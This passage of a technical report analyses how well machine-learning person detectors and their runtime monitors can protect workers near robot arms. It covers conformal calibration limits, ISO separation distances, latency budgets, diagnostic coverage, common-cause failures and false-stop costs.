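Successive video frames are the easiest case to overlook. Suppose a developer calibrates on 10,000 frames from 30 approaches, and in 300 of them the detector draws no box around the same crouching worker. Those frames supply 3% of the calibration values, so no finite cut-off exists for an α of 1%. If the recording had started a minute later, it might have left this worker out and produced a finite cut-off. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing one example from each driving scene, which in the cell would mean one value per approach.

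New clothing or a new layout changes the scores. If the factory introduces white hooded suits, a cut-off calibrated on workers in blue overalls no longer guarantees the maximum miss rate, just as the clear-day threshold failed at night. Retraining the detector also voids the guarantee, because the old scores came from a different network.

A developer who records for a whole year captures seasonal changes in light, including low winter sun, but the guarantee then applies to an approach on a random day of the year. If the detector misses 5% of people in two winter months and 0.2% in the other ten, the yearly average is 1%, but people who enter the cell in those two months face a miss rate five times the stated limit.

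A limit on the average miss rate does not limit the miss rate for each worker. Suppose the detector always misses one worker in 100, who wears a dark hood, and always finds the other 99. If all of them enter equally often, the average miss rate is 1%, but the detector misses this worker on every approach. For new employees, the guarantee depends on how many workers are in the calibration data, not how many approaches. If 1,000 approaches come from only 20 workers, conformal prediction cannot guarantee a maximum miss rate below 1/21, or 4.8%, for a new employee.

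The system can also change how people behave, which Luo and colleagues list as a question for future work. Workers who have seen the arm stop reliably may walk closer to it or kneel beside it more often than they did when the developer made the recordings.

### Why a subgroup can have a much higher miss rate

In the earlier example of ordinary production, five of every 1,000 approaches involve crouching people. With 1,000 calibration values and an α of 1%, nine values may lie above the cut-off, and the values for all five crouching people could be among them. The detector would then miss every crouching worker, and the guarantee would still hold. In the maintenance week, when half of the people crouch, the detector would miss at least half of everyone who approached.

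A guarantee for every individual case would solve this, but Andéol and colleagues point out that it is impossible without further assumptions. In *ReCIRC*, Marcondes e Resende and Graziadei (2026) describe the usual result as too much protection for easy cases and too little for hard ones. Their method estimates how each input's risk depends on the threshold, then adjusts the threshold so that different inputs have about the same risk. In all eight of their test settings, it had the lowest average risk for the worst-off group.

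The average guarantee of *ReCIRC* holds even if its risk estimates are wrong, but the protection of hard cases depends on them. If the network treats a crouching worker as floor, there is little basis for giving that image a high risk estimate. None of the paper's eight settings involved object detection.

### Weighting, separate groups and limited change

One remedy is to weight the recorded people to match the expected conditions. For the maintenance week, each of the five crouching people would count as 100 people and each upright person as about half a person. The weighted set is equivalent to only about 20 equally weighted people, because the five crouching people carry half the weight. If none of the five has a box, no finite cut-off exists, which at least reveals the problem before the maintenance begins.

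The developer has to know the new conditions in advance to choose such weights. Taylor and colleagues cite a weighting method that reduced the error from 24.6% to 19.6% in a simulation with sudden changes, where the target was 20%. They add that its weights are rules of thumb, because the remaining error depends on how much the old and new conditions differ, which nobody can measure in practice.

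Calibrating each group separately gives a guarantee for each. For a 1% limit on the miss rate, every group needs at least 99 people. In ordinary production, recording 99 crouching people would take about four and a half months, so the factory would probably have to stage the scenes. Covering every combination of four postures, five kinds of clothing and three kinds of lighting would mean 60 groups and almost 6,000 people.

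The machine also has to select the right group's threshold, but it cannot determine the posture of someone it has not detected. The safe choice is the lowest score threshold of all the groups, which produces the most false boxes. Conditions that affect the whole cell are easier to handle, since a light switch or a maintenance-mode switch can select the threshold. Taylor and colleagues, however, tried to recognise weather from the camera image and could not reliably identify fog.

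Other methods accept that conditions will change and widen the limit accordingly. They use the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions assign to any event. For a loss between 0 and 1, the simplest bound is:

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + total-variation distance

If the share of crouching people rises from 0.5% to 50% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.495. A 1% limit on the miss rate then becomes 50.5%, which is close to the actual rate if the detector misses everyone who crouches. The bound is more useful for small changes, but even these are too large for PL d. A distance of 0.001 adds one miss per 1,000 approaches to the limit, about 6,000 times the permitted rate.

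### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Online methods correct the threshold after each case instead of relying on old recordings. Luo and colleagues mention work by Gibbs and Candès of this kind as a possible extension of their own. A simple version for a person detector would be:

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the detector missed the person and 0 if it found them, and γ is the step size. With γ and α both at 0.01, each person found raises the score threshold by 0.0001 and each miss lowers it by 0.0099. These changes cancel out when the detector misses one person in 100. The miss rate therefore approaches 1% over time, even if clothing, light and layout keep changing, provided that some threshold can achieve that rate.

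The method adjusts the threshold in response to missed people, which is a serious drawback in a safety function. After a change of clothing, the detector would miss about 30 people before the method lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2.

It also needs a record of every miss, but a miss without an alarm is not recorded. The system records only the people it found, so the threshold keeps rising. At six approaches an hour, the threshold would rise by about 0.1 in a week, and the detector would miss more people without any sign of a problem.

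A second sensor could supply the missing labels, but if it reliably detected every person in time, it could stop the arm itself. Human reviewers could label the video afterwards, but if they checked a random 1% of the approaches and the detector missed one person in 1,000, they would find a miss about once every two years. To find the rest, they would have to watch all the footage in which neither the detector nor the monitor reported anything.

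## Can the machine reach a safe state in time after an alarm?

A correct alarm protects the operator only if the robot arm stops before the two meet. Each stage between the camera and the brakes takes time, while the operator keeps walking and the arm keeps moving. Machinery standards convert this time into a separation distance, so every delay that a monitor adds increases the floor space needed.

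### The separation distance, term by term

The robot cell would use speed and separation monitoring, in which the machine slows or stops so that its distance from the nearest person never falls below a minimum. The formula for this minimum comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning | Calculation |
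|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person travels before the robot has stopped | v_h × (T_r + T_s) |
| S_r | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | v_r × T_r |
| S_s | How far the robot travels while braking | From measurements or the robot's data sheet |
| C | How far a body part can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor responds | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_d | Uncertainty of the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor |
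| Z_r | Uncertainty of the robot's position | Depends on the robot |

v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the reaction time, and T_s is the braking time.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the formula to a small arm that moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 80 ms and stops in another 150 ms. The paper assumes that people approach at up to 0.8 m/s, and its values for the formula's last three terms add up to 0.12 m. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, S_p is 0.35 m. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, it would be 0.53 m. The extra 0.18 m is about four times as far as the arm travels before it stops.

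ISO has recently revised both standards that govern this calculation. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066 and covers the separation distance in the binding Annex L. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, point out that this makes previously recommended methods mandatory. The instruction handbook must now also give the response time of each safety function and the stopping distances for speed and separation monitoring. If a monitor is part of the safety function, the handbook must therefore include its delay.

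ISO 13855, revised in 2024, covers the positioning of safeguards on all kinds of machinery. It defines the separation distance as the distance between the hazard zone and the point where a protective device responds. It also renames the intrusion distance C "reaching distance". Where it differs from the robot standard, ISO 10218-2, the robot standard takes precedence.

The safety-equipment maker Pilz gives the formula for a moving hazard in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

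S = K × T + D_DS + S_M + Z

K is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for hands and arms, T is the overall response time, D_DS is the reaching distance, S_M is the machine's own travel and Z covers uncertainties. If the machine does not speed up while the system reacts, then brakes at a constant rate, S_M equals S_r + S_s. The two formulas then agree if they use the same speeds and allowances. Neither K value covers running, jumping or falling, which ISO excludes.

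### A latency budget for the robot cell

Suppose the camera records ten images a second. The monitor needs 50 ms per image, and the arm stops only after three consecutive alarms, which adds 200 ms for two more images. The other times are assumptions, except for the 35 ms, which the small detector EfficientDet-D0 needed in the earlier comparison.

| Stage | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
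| Waiting for the next image, and exposure | 110 ms | 110 ms |
| Transfer | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Detection | 35 ms | 35 ms |
| Monitoring | – | 50 ms |
| Alarm filtering | – | 200 ms |
| Safety logic and switching | 35 ms | 35 ms |
| Braking | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Total | 500 ms | 750 ms |

The first row includes a wait of up to 100 ms because a person can cross the boundary just after the camera has taken an image. With the person walking at 1.6 m/s and the arm moving towards them at 1.0 m/s, the distances are:

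| Term | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | 0.80 m | 1.20 m |
| S_r | 0.20 m | 0.45 m |
| S_s | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r (assumed) | 0.35 m | 0.35 m |
| S_p | 1.50 m | 2.15 m |

The extra 250 ms adds 0.25 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.65 m to the required separation distance. If the arm can reach 1 metre in every direction, the circle the system has to cover grows from 19.6 to 31.2 square metres, an increase of 59%.

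The arm does not have to stop for every worker in this larger circle. If the detector's own stop signal bypasses the monitor, a worker whom the detector reports can still come as close as 1.50 m before the arm has to stop. But the monitor has to recognise a miss while the worker is at least 2.15 m away, where people look smaller and are harder to detect.

### What measured delays would cost

Researchers have timed some of the uncertainty methods described earlier. The last column gives the distance covered during the time each method adds, at a combined speed of 2.6 m/s.

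| Method | Added time per image | Added distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five parallel decoder passes with dropout (Yang and colleagues) | 8 ms | 0.02 m |
| Five decoders in sequence (Yang and colleagues) | 43 ms | 0.11 m |
| Ten dropout passes of the late layers (Kraus and Dietmayer) | 137 ms | 0.36 m |
| Ten dropout passes of the whole network (Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues) | 155 ms | 0.40 m |
| Fifty dropout passes of the late layers (Kraus and Dietmayer) | 792 ms | 2.06 m |

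These distances are probably too short for a safety calculation, which needs the longest delay rather than a typical one. Pilz explains that a designer who measures T must use the highest of ten values. Ten measurements may be enough for a contactor, but a graphics processor that also runs other programs can have rare long delays. If one image in 100 takes unusually long, ten measurements have only about a 10% chance of including one.

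The interval between frames can matter more than computing time. TRIM's small network takes 0.16 ms per frame, but its lidar test data contained one frame every half second. A person could walk for up to 0.5 seconds before the next frame, which would reduce the available distance in the robot cell by 1.3 m.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* lists three requirements for a monitor: preventing dangerous states, keeping the system available, and staying within limits on execution time and hardware. It warns that monitors that repeat the network's calculation or store many internal features may be too slow for real-time use.

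### Fewer false stops for more distance

An alarm filter ignores brief alarms, such as one caused by a reflection in a single image. Assume that the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of correctly handled images and flags 90% of images in which the detector misses someone. If errors in successive images were independent, the filter would have these effects:

| Consecutive alarms required | Added delay | Added distance | False alarms that pass the filter | Misses flagged within the delay |
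|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 100 images | 90% |
| 2 | 100 ms | 0.26 m | 1 in 10,000 | 81% |
| 3 | 200 ms | 0.52 m | 1 in 1 million | 73% |
| 5 | 400 ms | 1.04 m | 1 in 10 billion | 59% |

Besides increasing the distance the machine travels before it stops, the filter lowers recall, because a single image without an alarm restarts the count. A monitor that would have medium coverage without a filter has low coverage if the filter requires two or three consecutive alarms, and coverage below 60% if it requires five.

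A rule that requires alarms in any two of three successive images needs the same 200 ms allowance as one that requires three in a row. It would flag 97% of misses instead of 73%, but give a false alarm about once in 3,400 images instead of once in a million.

Filters would remove fewer false alarms from real images than the table shows. Steam that drifts through the cell for ten seconds can cause 100 false alarms in a row, and no filter in the table would remove them. Filters would also lose less recall than the table shows, because successive images of a missed worker are much alike. A camera that takes 30 images a second would reduce the delay for three alarms to 67 ms, or 0.17 m of travel, but its successive images would be even more alike.

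Some monitors need several images by design. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes one that detects flickering, where an object repeatedly appears and disappears in a video. The latency budget should also include the time this monitor needs to recognise the pattern.

A designer can reduce the effect of the filtering delay by slowing the arm at the first alarm and stopping it at the third. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the robot standard defines reduced speed as at most 250 mm/s. At that speed the arm would cover 0.05 m in 200 ms instead of 0.20 m, although the operator would still walk 0.32 m. The benefit is larger if the slow speed is itself a safe state. ISO accepts that a machine can achieve the intended risk reduction while its parts are still moving. The designer would have to show that contact at that speed cannot injure anyone, including someone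 the arm presses against a fixture.

### Why frequent checks are not enough

A monitor that checks ten images a second performs 36,000 tests an hour, far more than the 600 that the test-rate rule for Category 2 requires at six demands an hour. This frequency does not help with missed people. A test can reveal a broken contactor before the operator arrives, but the detector's failure to recognise a crouching worker appears only once the worker is in the image, so checks on an empty floor cannot reveal it.

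Such misses can be covered only by the rule's other option, testing on demand and preventing the hazard. In the example, the monitor's check counts if the first of the three alarms comes from an image taken before the worker crosses the 2.15 m line, or from the first image taken after the crossing. If the alarms start later, the miss counts as undetected.

A wider camera view gives the monitor more chances to raise an alarm in time. An operator who walks straight towards the arm from 4 metres away takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the line and appears in 11 or 12 images on the way. If a rack hides the operator until they are 1.5 metres from the arm, the camera captures no images of them before they cross the line.

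### When the person is already too close

Suppose the first alarm comes from an image in which the operator is 1.0 m from the arm. The system needs 150 ms to process the image and start braking, or 350 ms with the filter. If the operator keeps approaching at the assumed speed, and the arm does too until it brakes, the arm is moving at 0.88 m/s when they collide with the filter and 0.04 m/s without it. If the operator is kneeling and stays still, the arm stops half a metre away even with the filter, but the designer cannot rely on the operator staying still.

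Speed and separation monitoring normally avoids this situation by reducing the robot's speed as a person approaches. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives the highest permitted speed from the current distance S. With a constant deceleration a, solving the separation formula for the robot's speed gives:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² + 2a × (S − C)) − a × T_r − v_h

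Here C is the total of all three allowances, 0.35 m in the example. Braking to a stop from 1.0 m/s in 300 ms means decelerating at 3.33 m/s².

| Distance to the person | Permitted speed, 200 ms reaction time | Permitted speed, 450 ms reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15 m | 1.61 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.44 m/s | 0 |
| 0.67 m | 0 | 0 |

The calculation needs a measured distance, but most of the monitors described so far only indicate that the detector may have missed someone in the image, not where they are. After such an alarm, the software has to treat the nearest place a person could be as occupied, so the machine usually has to stop.

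Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that standard methods cause needless halts because they assume a constant human speed. They instead use the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot during a worst-case stop, and they tested this method on an industrial arm. It could recover some of the lost floor space when the system tracks the person. If the system misses someone, it can't measure their acceleration, so the designer would have to go back to assuming a fixed speed such as 1.6 m/s.

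The opposite error is more dangerous. If an operator stands 1.0 m away and then crouches, the detector may stop detecting them, and software that assumes the floor is empty whenever there are no detections would let the arm speed up. It is safer for the software to keep the person's last known position until the detector has registered them leaving. If someone can stand entirely inside the protected area, ISO also requires measures against an unexpected restart while they are there. In the cell, that could be a reset button outside the area, placed where the operator can see the whole floor.

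### Choosing a response to the alarm

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* reports that most studies of monitors don't cover what happens after the alarm. The survey groups recovery actions by what they change, and several of them are poorly suited to the robot cell.

The most common response to an alarm is to switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the faulty perception. The survey notes that such controllers are hard to design when the machine needs a learned network to interpret its surroundings, so complex systems tend to hand control to a human or brake. Handing over control is dangerous when the situation requires a fast reaction. In the cell, each second that a remote supervisor takes to press a stop button would add 2.6 m to the separation distance. Emergency braking suits a robot arm better than a car on a motorway, where it may be unsafe, according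 to the survey.

Other actions try to repair the image. Software can remove haze, correct the exposure or fill in damaged pixels, and the detector then processes the image again. This takes more time, and filling in pixels particularly risks hiding a person, because the software replaces the damaged area with something plausible, which in the robot cell may well be bare floor. Repair can therefore help resume production after a stop, but it can't replace the stop.

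A system can also use a backup sensor. According to the survey, this is suitable for camera faults but not for familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as people in winter clothes. That is true of a second camera with a similar network, but too pessimistic for a distance sensor, which responds to a worker in a hooded suit as it does to any other object. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner controls the arm without recognising people. It slows the arm in proportion to how far an object has moved into an outer warning field, and stops it when someone enters the inner protective field. If the warning field began at 3.0 m and the protective field at 1.5 m, an object at 2.25 m would halve the speed.

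A scanner of this kind could take over from the camera when the monitor raises an alarm. It would have to be running already, because its start-up time would otherwise count towards the separation distance. The system could also enlarge the scanner's protective field after an alarm, although someone may already be standing in the added area.

The best response also depends on the machine:

| Response | Fixed arm | Mobile robot | Balancing humanoid |
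|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brakes hold the arm, and cutting the power is usually safe | Usually safe, but hard braking can throw off the load | Must stay powered to remain upright |
| Slow down | Shortens the arm's travel and may allow production to continue | Also shortens the braking distance | Makes it easier to keep balance during a later stop |
| Enlarge the protected zone | Needs free floor around the cell | The zone moves with the vehicle and may not fit in an aisle | Must allow for a long and variable stopping time |
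| Use another sensor | A scanner can cover the floor around the arm | A scanner can travel with the vehicle | Helps to find the person but does not make the stop safer |

The survey also describes a slower response, in which the system stores the images that triggered alarms so that developers can label them and retrain the detector. This may prevent similar misses later, but it does not protect the worker in the image.

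### Machines that fall when the power goes off

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a walking humanoid falls over when its power is cut, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Safety standards for machinery assume that a machine without power comes to a harmless standstill. The humanoid's safe state is instead standing still under active control, which lasts only as long as its balancing software works.

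The researchers, who work at Siemens, built a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres in which a humanoid moves small cubes. A light curtain guards the open side. They give the following times for a stop:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Safety input | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
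| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which corresponds to a wireless delay of 39 ms. If the delay reaches the full 192 ms that the system allows before it treats the connection as lost, the total is 1.27 seconds, and a person walks 2.0 m in that time. The camera, detector, monitor and filter from the earlier example would take 415 ms instead of the light curtain's 11 ms, which would raise the total to almost 1.7 seconds.

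The stopping time depends on where the robot is in its step. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it has to place that foot first. Stopping too abruptly can itself cause a fall. The separation distance must therefore allow for the worst moment in the step and for the possibility that the robot is walking towards the person.

The robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling in all 12 tests in which the researchers interrupted communication. With so few tests, the share of such stops that end in a fall could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for monitor recall.

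The electrical part of the chain is easier to assess. In a Siemens reference design for a conventional machine, two contactors cut the power. Their probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹, and the whole chain reaches performance level e. The humanoid has no contactors in this role, and nobody has established a PFH for its balancing software. The complete safety function would therefore lack a PFH even if a monitor caught every person the detector missed.

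The robot also has a lidar that stops it in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues leave this function out of their safety argument because they have not established its performance level, diagnostic coverage or independence. A monitor on the robot's own computer would face the same objection, since that computer is not safety-rated.

The researchers suggest limiting the robot's walking speed and how often it has to stop until better evidence exists. Each false alarm from a monitor causes another stop, which reduces production and could make a humanoid fall.

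## How much diagnostic credit would today's monitors earn, and how many false stops would they cause?

If an assessor accepted monitor recall in place of diagnostic coverage (DC), despite the objections to doing so, a monitor would need a recall of at least 60% for low coverage, 90% for medium and 99% for high. Any monitor can reach these figures by raising alarms often enough, so the coverage band means little without the false-alarm rate at that recall.

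### One monitor across the coverage bands

*TRIM*, which describes the failure predictor for a lidar detector, reports false-alarm rates at a range of recalls. The table shows results for the predictor's best version, except in the last row, which gives the range across all versions. The last column is calculated using the 918 test frames with errors and the 5,101 without.

| Monitor recall | Coverage band | False-alarm rate | False alarms for each error caught |
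|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 24% | 2.7 |
| 80% | Low | 50% | 3.5 |
| 90% | Medium | 64% | 4.0 |
| 95% | Medium | 76% | 4.4 |
| 99% | High | 92–95% | 5.2–5.3 |

A monitor that raised alarms at random would produce 5.6 false alarms for each error caught, at any recall. At 99% recall, TRIM is therefore hardly better than chance. At 90% recall, it flags 68% of all frames, and a machine that stopped for each of them would rarely move. A designer who wanted only low diagnostic coverage would aim for just over 60% recall, because the simplified PFH method gives no extra credit for 80%. The false-alarm rate would then be between 24% and 50%.

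These rates may be optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the test frames. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, recall averaged 66% over three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The same design could therefore qualify for low coverage after one training run and none after another.

The figures come from lidar frames recorded in road traffic, and the errors include missed lorries as well as missed pedestrians. A box also counted as a miss if its centre was more than 3 metres from the real object. A monitor for a factory camera could do better or worse.

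### Which other results fit the bands

A result can be placed in a band only if it includes the share of the detector's misses that the monitor caught. The table lists the results described earlier that include this share or enough information to work out a minimum for it.

| Monitor | What counts as a miss | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person detector (Schwaiger and colleagues) | Image with a missed person | 3–20% | 0.3–1.3% | None |
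| Body-part check (Schwaiger and colleagues) | Image with a missed person | 40–52% | 2.7–6.3% | None |
| KGFP, ordinary photographs | Missed person | At least 67% | 5% (nominal) | At least low |
| KGFP, rain, snow and fog | Missed person | At least 22% | Not reported | Unclear |
| Flight limits (Torens and colleagues) | Missed mannequin | At least 84% | Not reported | At least low |
| Image and box checks (Guerin and colleagues) | Simulated accident | 50% | 80% of driving time lost | None |
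| Lidar braking monitor (Terrosi and colleagues) | Simulated crash | 57–76% | 0.4–1% per step | None or low |

No row in the table demonstrates medium coverage. The 84% for the flight limits depends on test flights that deliberately broke those limits, and the two KGFP figures are minimums, so the true values could be much higher. Only the last two rows count whole events, as a safety function must, and both come from simulated cars.

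Most other published results cannot be converted into diagnostic credit. The studies of confidence, dropout and ensembles do not report what share of missed people would have triggered an alarm, and the usual novelty benchmarks leave out missed objects. The conformal prediction studies of object detectors had no separate monitor, so they could not measure a monitor's recall. Aslam and colleagues tested only three scenes, which is too few to support a percentage.

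### From recall to dangerous failures per hour

A coverage band is only an intermediate result. The performance level depends on PFH, which ISO describes in ISO/TR 13849-3, a technical report from March 2026, as the frequency of unmet demands on the safety function. An approach that both the detector and the monitor miss is such an unmet demand. With d approaches per hour, a share m that the detector misses and a monitor recall of r:

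dangerous failures per hour = d × m × (1 − r)

In a busier version of the robot cell, people approach the arm ten times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 1,000. Without a monitor, this gives 0.01 dangerous failures per hour, or about one every four days of continuous running. A monitor with 99% recall reduces this to 0.0001 per hour, or about one every 14 months. Although 99% is high coverage, the function does not even reach performance level a, which requires fewer than 0.0001 dangerous failures per hour.

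Performance level d and SIL 2 both require fewer than one in a million per hour. The monitor would therefore need:

r > 1 − 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻² = 99.99%

A better detector or fewer approaches would lower this requirement:

| Approaches | Share missed | Dangerous failures per hour, no monitor | With 99% recall | Recall needed for PL d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 an hour | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | Over 99.99% |
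| 10 an hour | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | Over 99.9% |
| 10 an hour | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | Over 99% |
| 1 an hour | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | Over 99.9% |
| 1 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | Over 97.6% |
| 1 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ | No monitor needed |

Moving the scrap bin outside the cell, so that people walk in once an hour instead of ten times, helps as much as making the detector ten times better. It may help more, because Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor can catch a smaller share of the misses that remain after further training.

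The coverage bands work for hardware because the parts rarely fail. For Categories B to 3, ISO 13849-1 credits a channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of at most 100 years, however good its components are. The circular saw in the earlier example had 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour before diagnostics, so tests that caught 74% of them were enough to bring the rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Before diagnostics, the detector in the busier cell misses an approach every 100 hours on average, which is about 4,500 times the saw's failure rate.

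### When the detector and monitor miss the same people

Designers often estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the detector's miss rate by the monitor's. This is exact if testers measured the monitor's miss rate on people the detector missed, but it can be badly wrong if they measured it on people in general.

The miss rates of a person detector and a body-part network can be multiplied only if their errors are independent, meaning that the body-part network finds a person the detector missed as easily as it finds anyone else. If the detector misses one person in 1,000 and the body-part network, tested separately, misses one in 100, then with independent errors both would miss only one person in 100,000. But a worker crouching in shadow behind a conveyor is hard for both networks to detect, so they will probably miss the same person more often than that.

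If the monitor cannot recognise a share s of the detector's misses under any circumstances, and catches a share v of the others, then:

uncaught share = s + (1 − s) × (1 − v)

The next table uses the busier cell, with 0.01 misses per hour, and a monitor that catches 99% of the misses it can recognise.

| Misses invisible to the monitor | Actual monitor recall | Coverage band | Dangerous failures per hour |
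|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | High | 0.00010 |
| 1% | 98% | Medium | 0.00020 |
| 10% | 89% | Low | 0.00109 |
| 50% | 49.5% | None | 0.00505 |

If the monitor cannot detect half of the misses, a dangerous failure occurs about every eight days instead of every 14 months. Getting better at catching the other half barely changes this, because even if the monitor caught all of them, 0.005 dangerous failures per hour would remain. Reaching PL d would require that fewer than one miss in 10,000 be undetectable by the monitor.

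*RAMS* (2026), an extreme example of this dependence, describes a program that saves computing power by switching between small, medium and large detectors. As a safety measure, the program switches to a larger detector when the current one finds a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. On street images from KITTI, the smallest detector found only 24.2% of these road users. When it misses all of them in a frame, the safety measure has no effect, even though a larger detector would help most in those frames.

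The paper puts the share of such frames at about 76%. That estimate counts each missed road user as a separate frame, and the paper's frame miss rate of 55.3% suggests a lower figure. Either way, the safety measure fails because its trigger comes from the detector it is supposed to back up. The researchers suggest a separate fast classifier for road users as a possible remedy.

### How the standards treat common causes

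When a single cause disables two channels, engineers call it a common-cause failure. For example, an overvoltage can destroy both the main processor and its test equipment. Two networks whose training images contain few crouching people can similarly fail together, although nothing is broken.

ISO/TR 13849-3 includes common causes in its PFH formulas, which ISO derives from Markov models. Such a model describes the control system by a set of states, for example one in which everything works and another in which the test channel has failed unnoticed. The system moves from state to state at constant rates. For a single channel with a test channel, the formulas use these quantities:

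- the dangerous failure rates of the functional channel and the test channel
- the functional channel's DC
- the test rate and, in some cases, the demand rate
- the mission time, which is how long the system stays in service
- the common-cause factor β, which expresses how strongly the failures of the two channels are linked

A test with high DC therefore does not help while the test channel is broken, or when a common cause disables both the test channel and the channel it tests. ISO states that common causes affect single-channel systems with tests as well as systems with two redundant channels.

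The simplified procedure in ISO 13849-1 fixes β at 2%, but the new technical report allows other values. A detector and monitor that share half of their misses would correspond very roughly to a β of 50%. Even if they shared only 2% of their misses, the shared misses would add 0.0002 dangerous failures per hour in the busier cell, which is 200 times the limit for PL d.

However, designers cannot simply enter the detector's miss rate into these formulas. The technical report assumes constant failure rates and excludes systematic failures, such as misses by an intact network. It also assumes that a repair makes the channel as good as new, but a restart does not change which people the network misses. For hardware, the formulas need the number of approaches only in some cases, to determine whether a test comes before the next demand, whereas for a learned detector, twice as many approaches mean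 twice as many misses.

The usual measures against common-cause failures do not help here either. DGUV lists overvoltage and other environmental influences as typical concerns, with filters and shielding among the remedies. These measures protect the processors but do not fill gaps in the training data.

### How much production do false alarms cost?

The PFH does not include false stops, because the models in ISO/TR 13849-3 leave out failures that lead to a safe state. This keeps the estimate conservative but hides the disruption caused by a monitor that triggers too easily.

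If a monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of the frames the detector handled correctly, and the camera records ten frames a second, it gives one false alarm every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour. The busier cell has only one missed approach in 100 hours, so the monitor would raise about 180,000 false alarms for each miss it could catch.

The table converts false-alarm rates into downtime. It assumes that false alarms occur independently, that each one stops the arm, and that an operator needs 30 seconds to check the floor and press the reset button.

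| False-alarm rate per frame | Average running time between stops | Stops per hour | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 seconds | 113 | 94% |
| 1% | 10 seconds | 90 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 100 seconds | 28 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 17 minutes | 3.5 | 3% |
| 0.001% | 2.8 hours | 0.4 | 0.3% |

In practice, false alarms tend to come in groups, which reduces the number of stops. If the same 5% came in runs of 20 frames, each run would cause one stop, but the arm would still be idle more than 40% of the time. An alarm filter can remove brief alarms but requires more separation distance, and slowing the arm instead of stopping it loses less production. Without these measures, limiting false stops to about one in three hours would require a false alarm rate of no more than one frame in 100,000, and none of the measured monitors comes close to that.

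*RESCUE* (2026) calculates when the cost of false alarms exceeds their benefit for robots controlled by learned policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Its break-even rate is the false-alarm rate at which stopping the robot costs as much as it saves. The calculation includes how often the robot fails, how long a task takes and how early the alarm comes. The researchers tested a monitor that counts the steps since the robot last made progress, on two policies in a set of simulated tasks:

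| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the monitor detected | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even rate for a perfect monitor | 2.78–3.32% | 2.02–2.39% |

The monitor's false-alarm rate was about seven times the break-even rate on one policy and about sixteen times on the other. Even a monitor that detected every failure at the start could not have justified a false-alarm rate of 5%. These calculations weigh wasted time against failed tasks. Missing a person is far more serious than failing a task, so a factory should accept many more false stops per miss, but not so many that the machine can't do its work.

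The researchers had also set the alarm threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new tasks was about 7%. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports a similar problem with detectors that search for people from the air. None of the detectors kept to its preset rate of false detections at new locations. When a larger model on the ground rechecked the candidates, the false-detection rate stayed within 1.6 times the target.

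To save bandwidth, the aircraft sent only the 16 most promising image sections for that second check, which left out some people the detector had found. For one detector, the sections sent contained the person in 71% of cases, compared with 81% for all its detections. The results also varied too much between locations to show that the check itself reduced false detections.

### What happens when people work around the monitor

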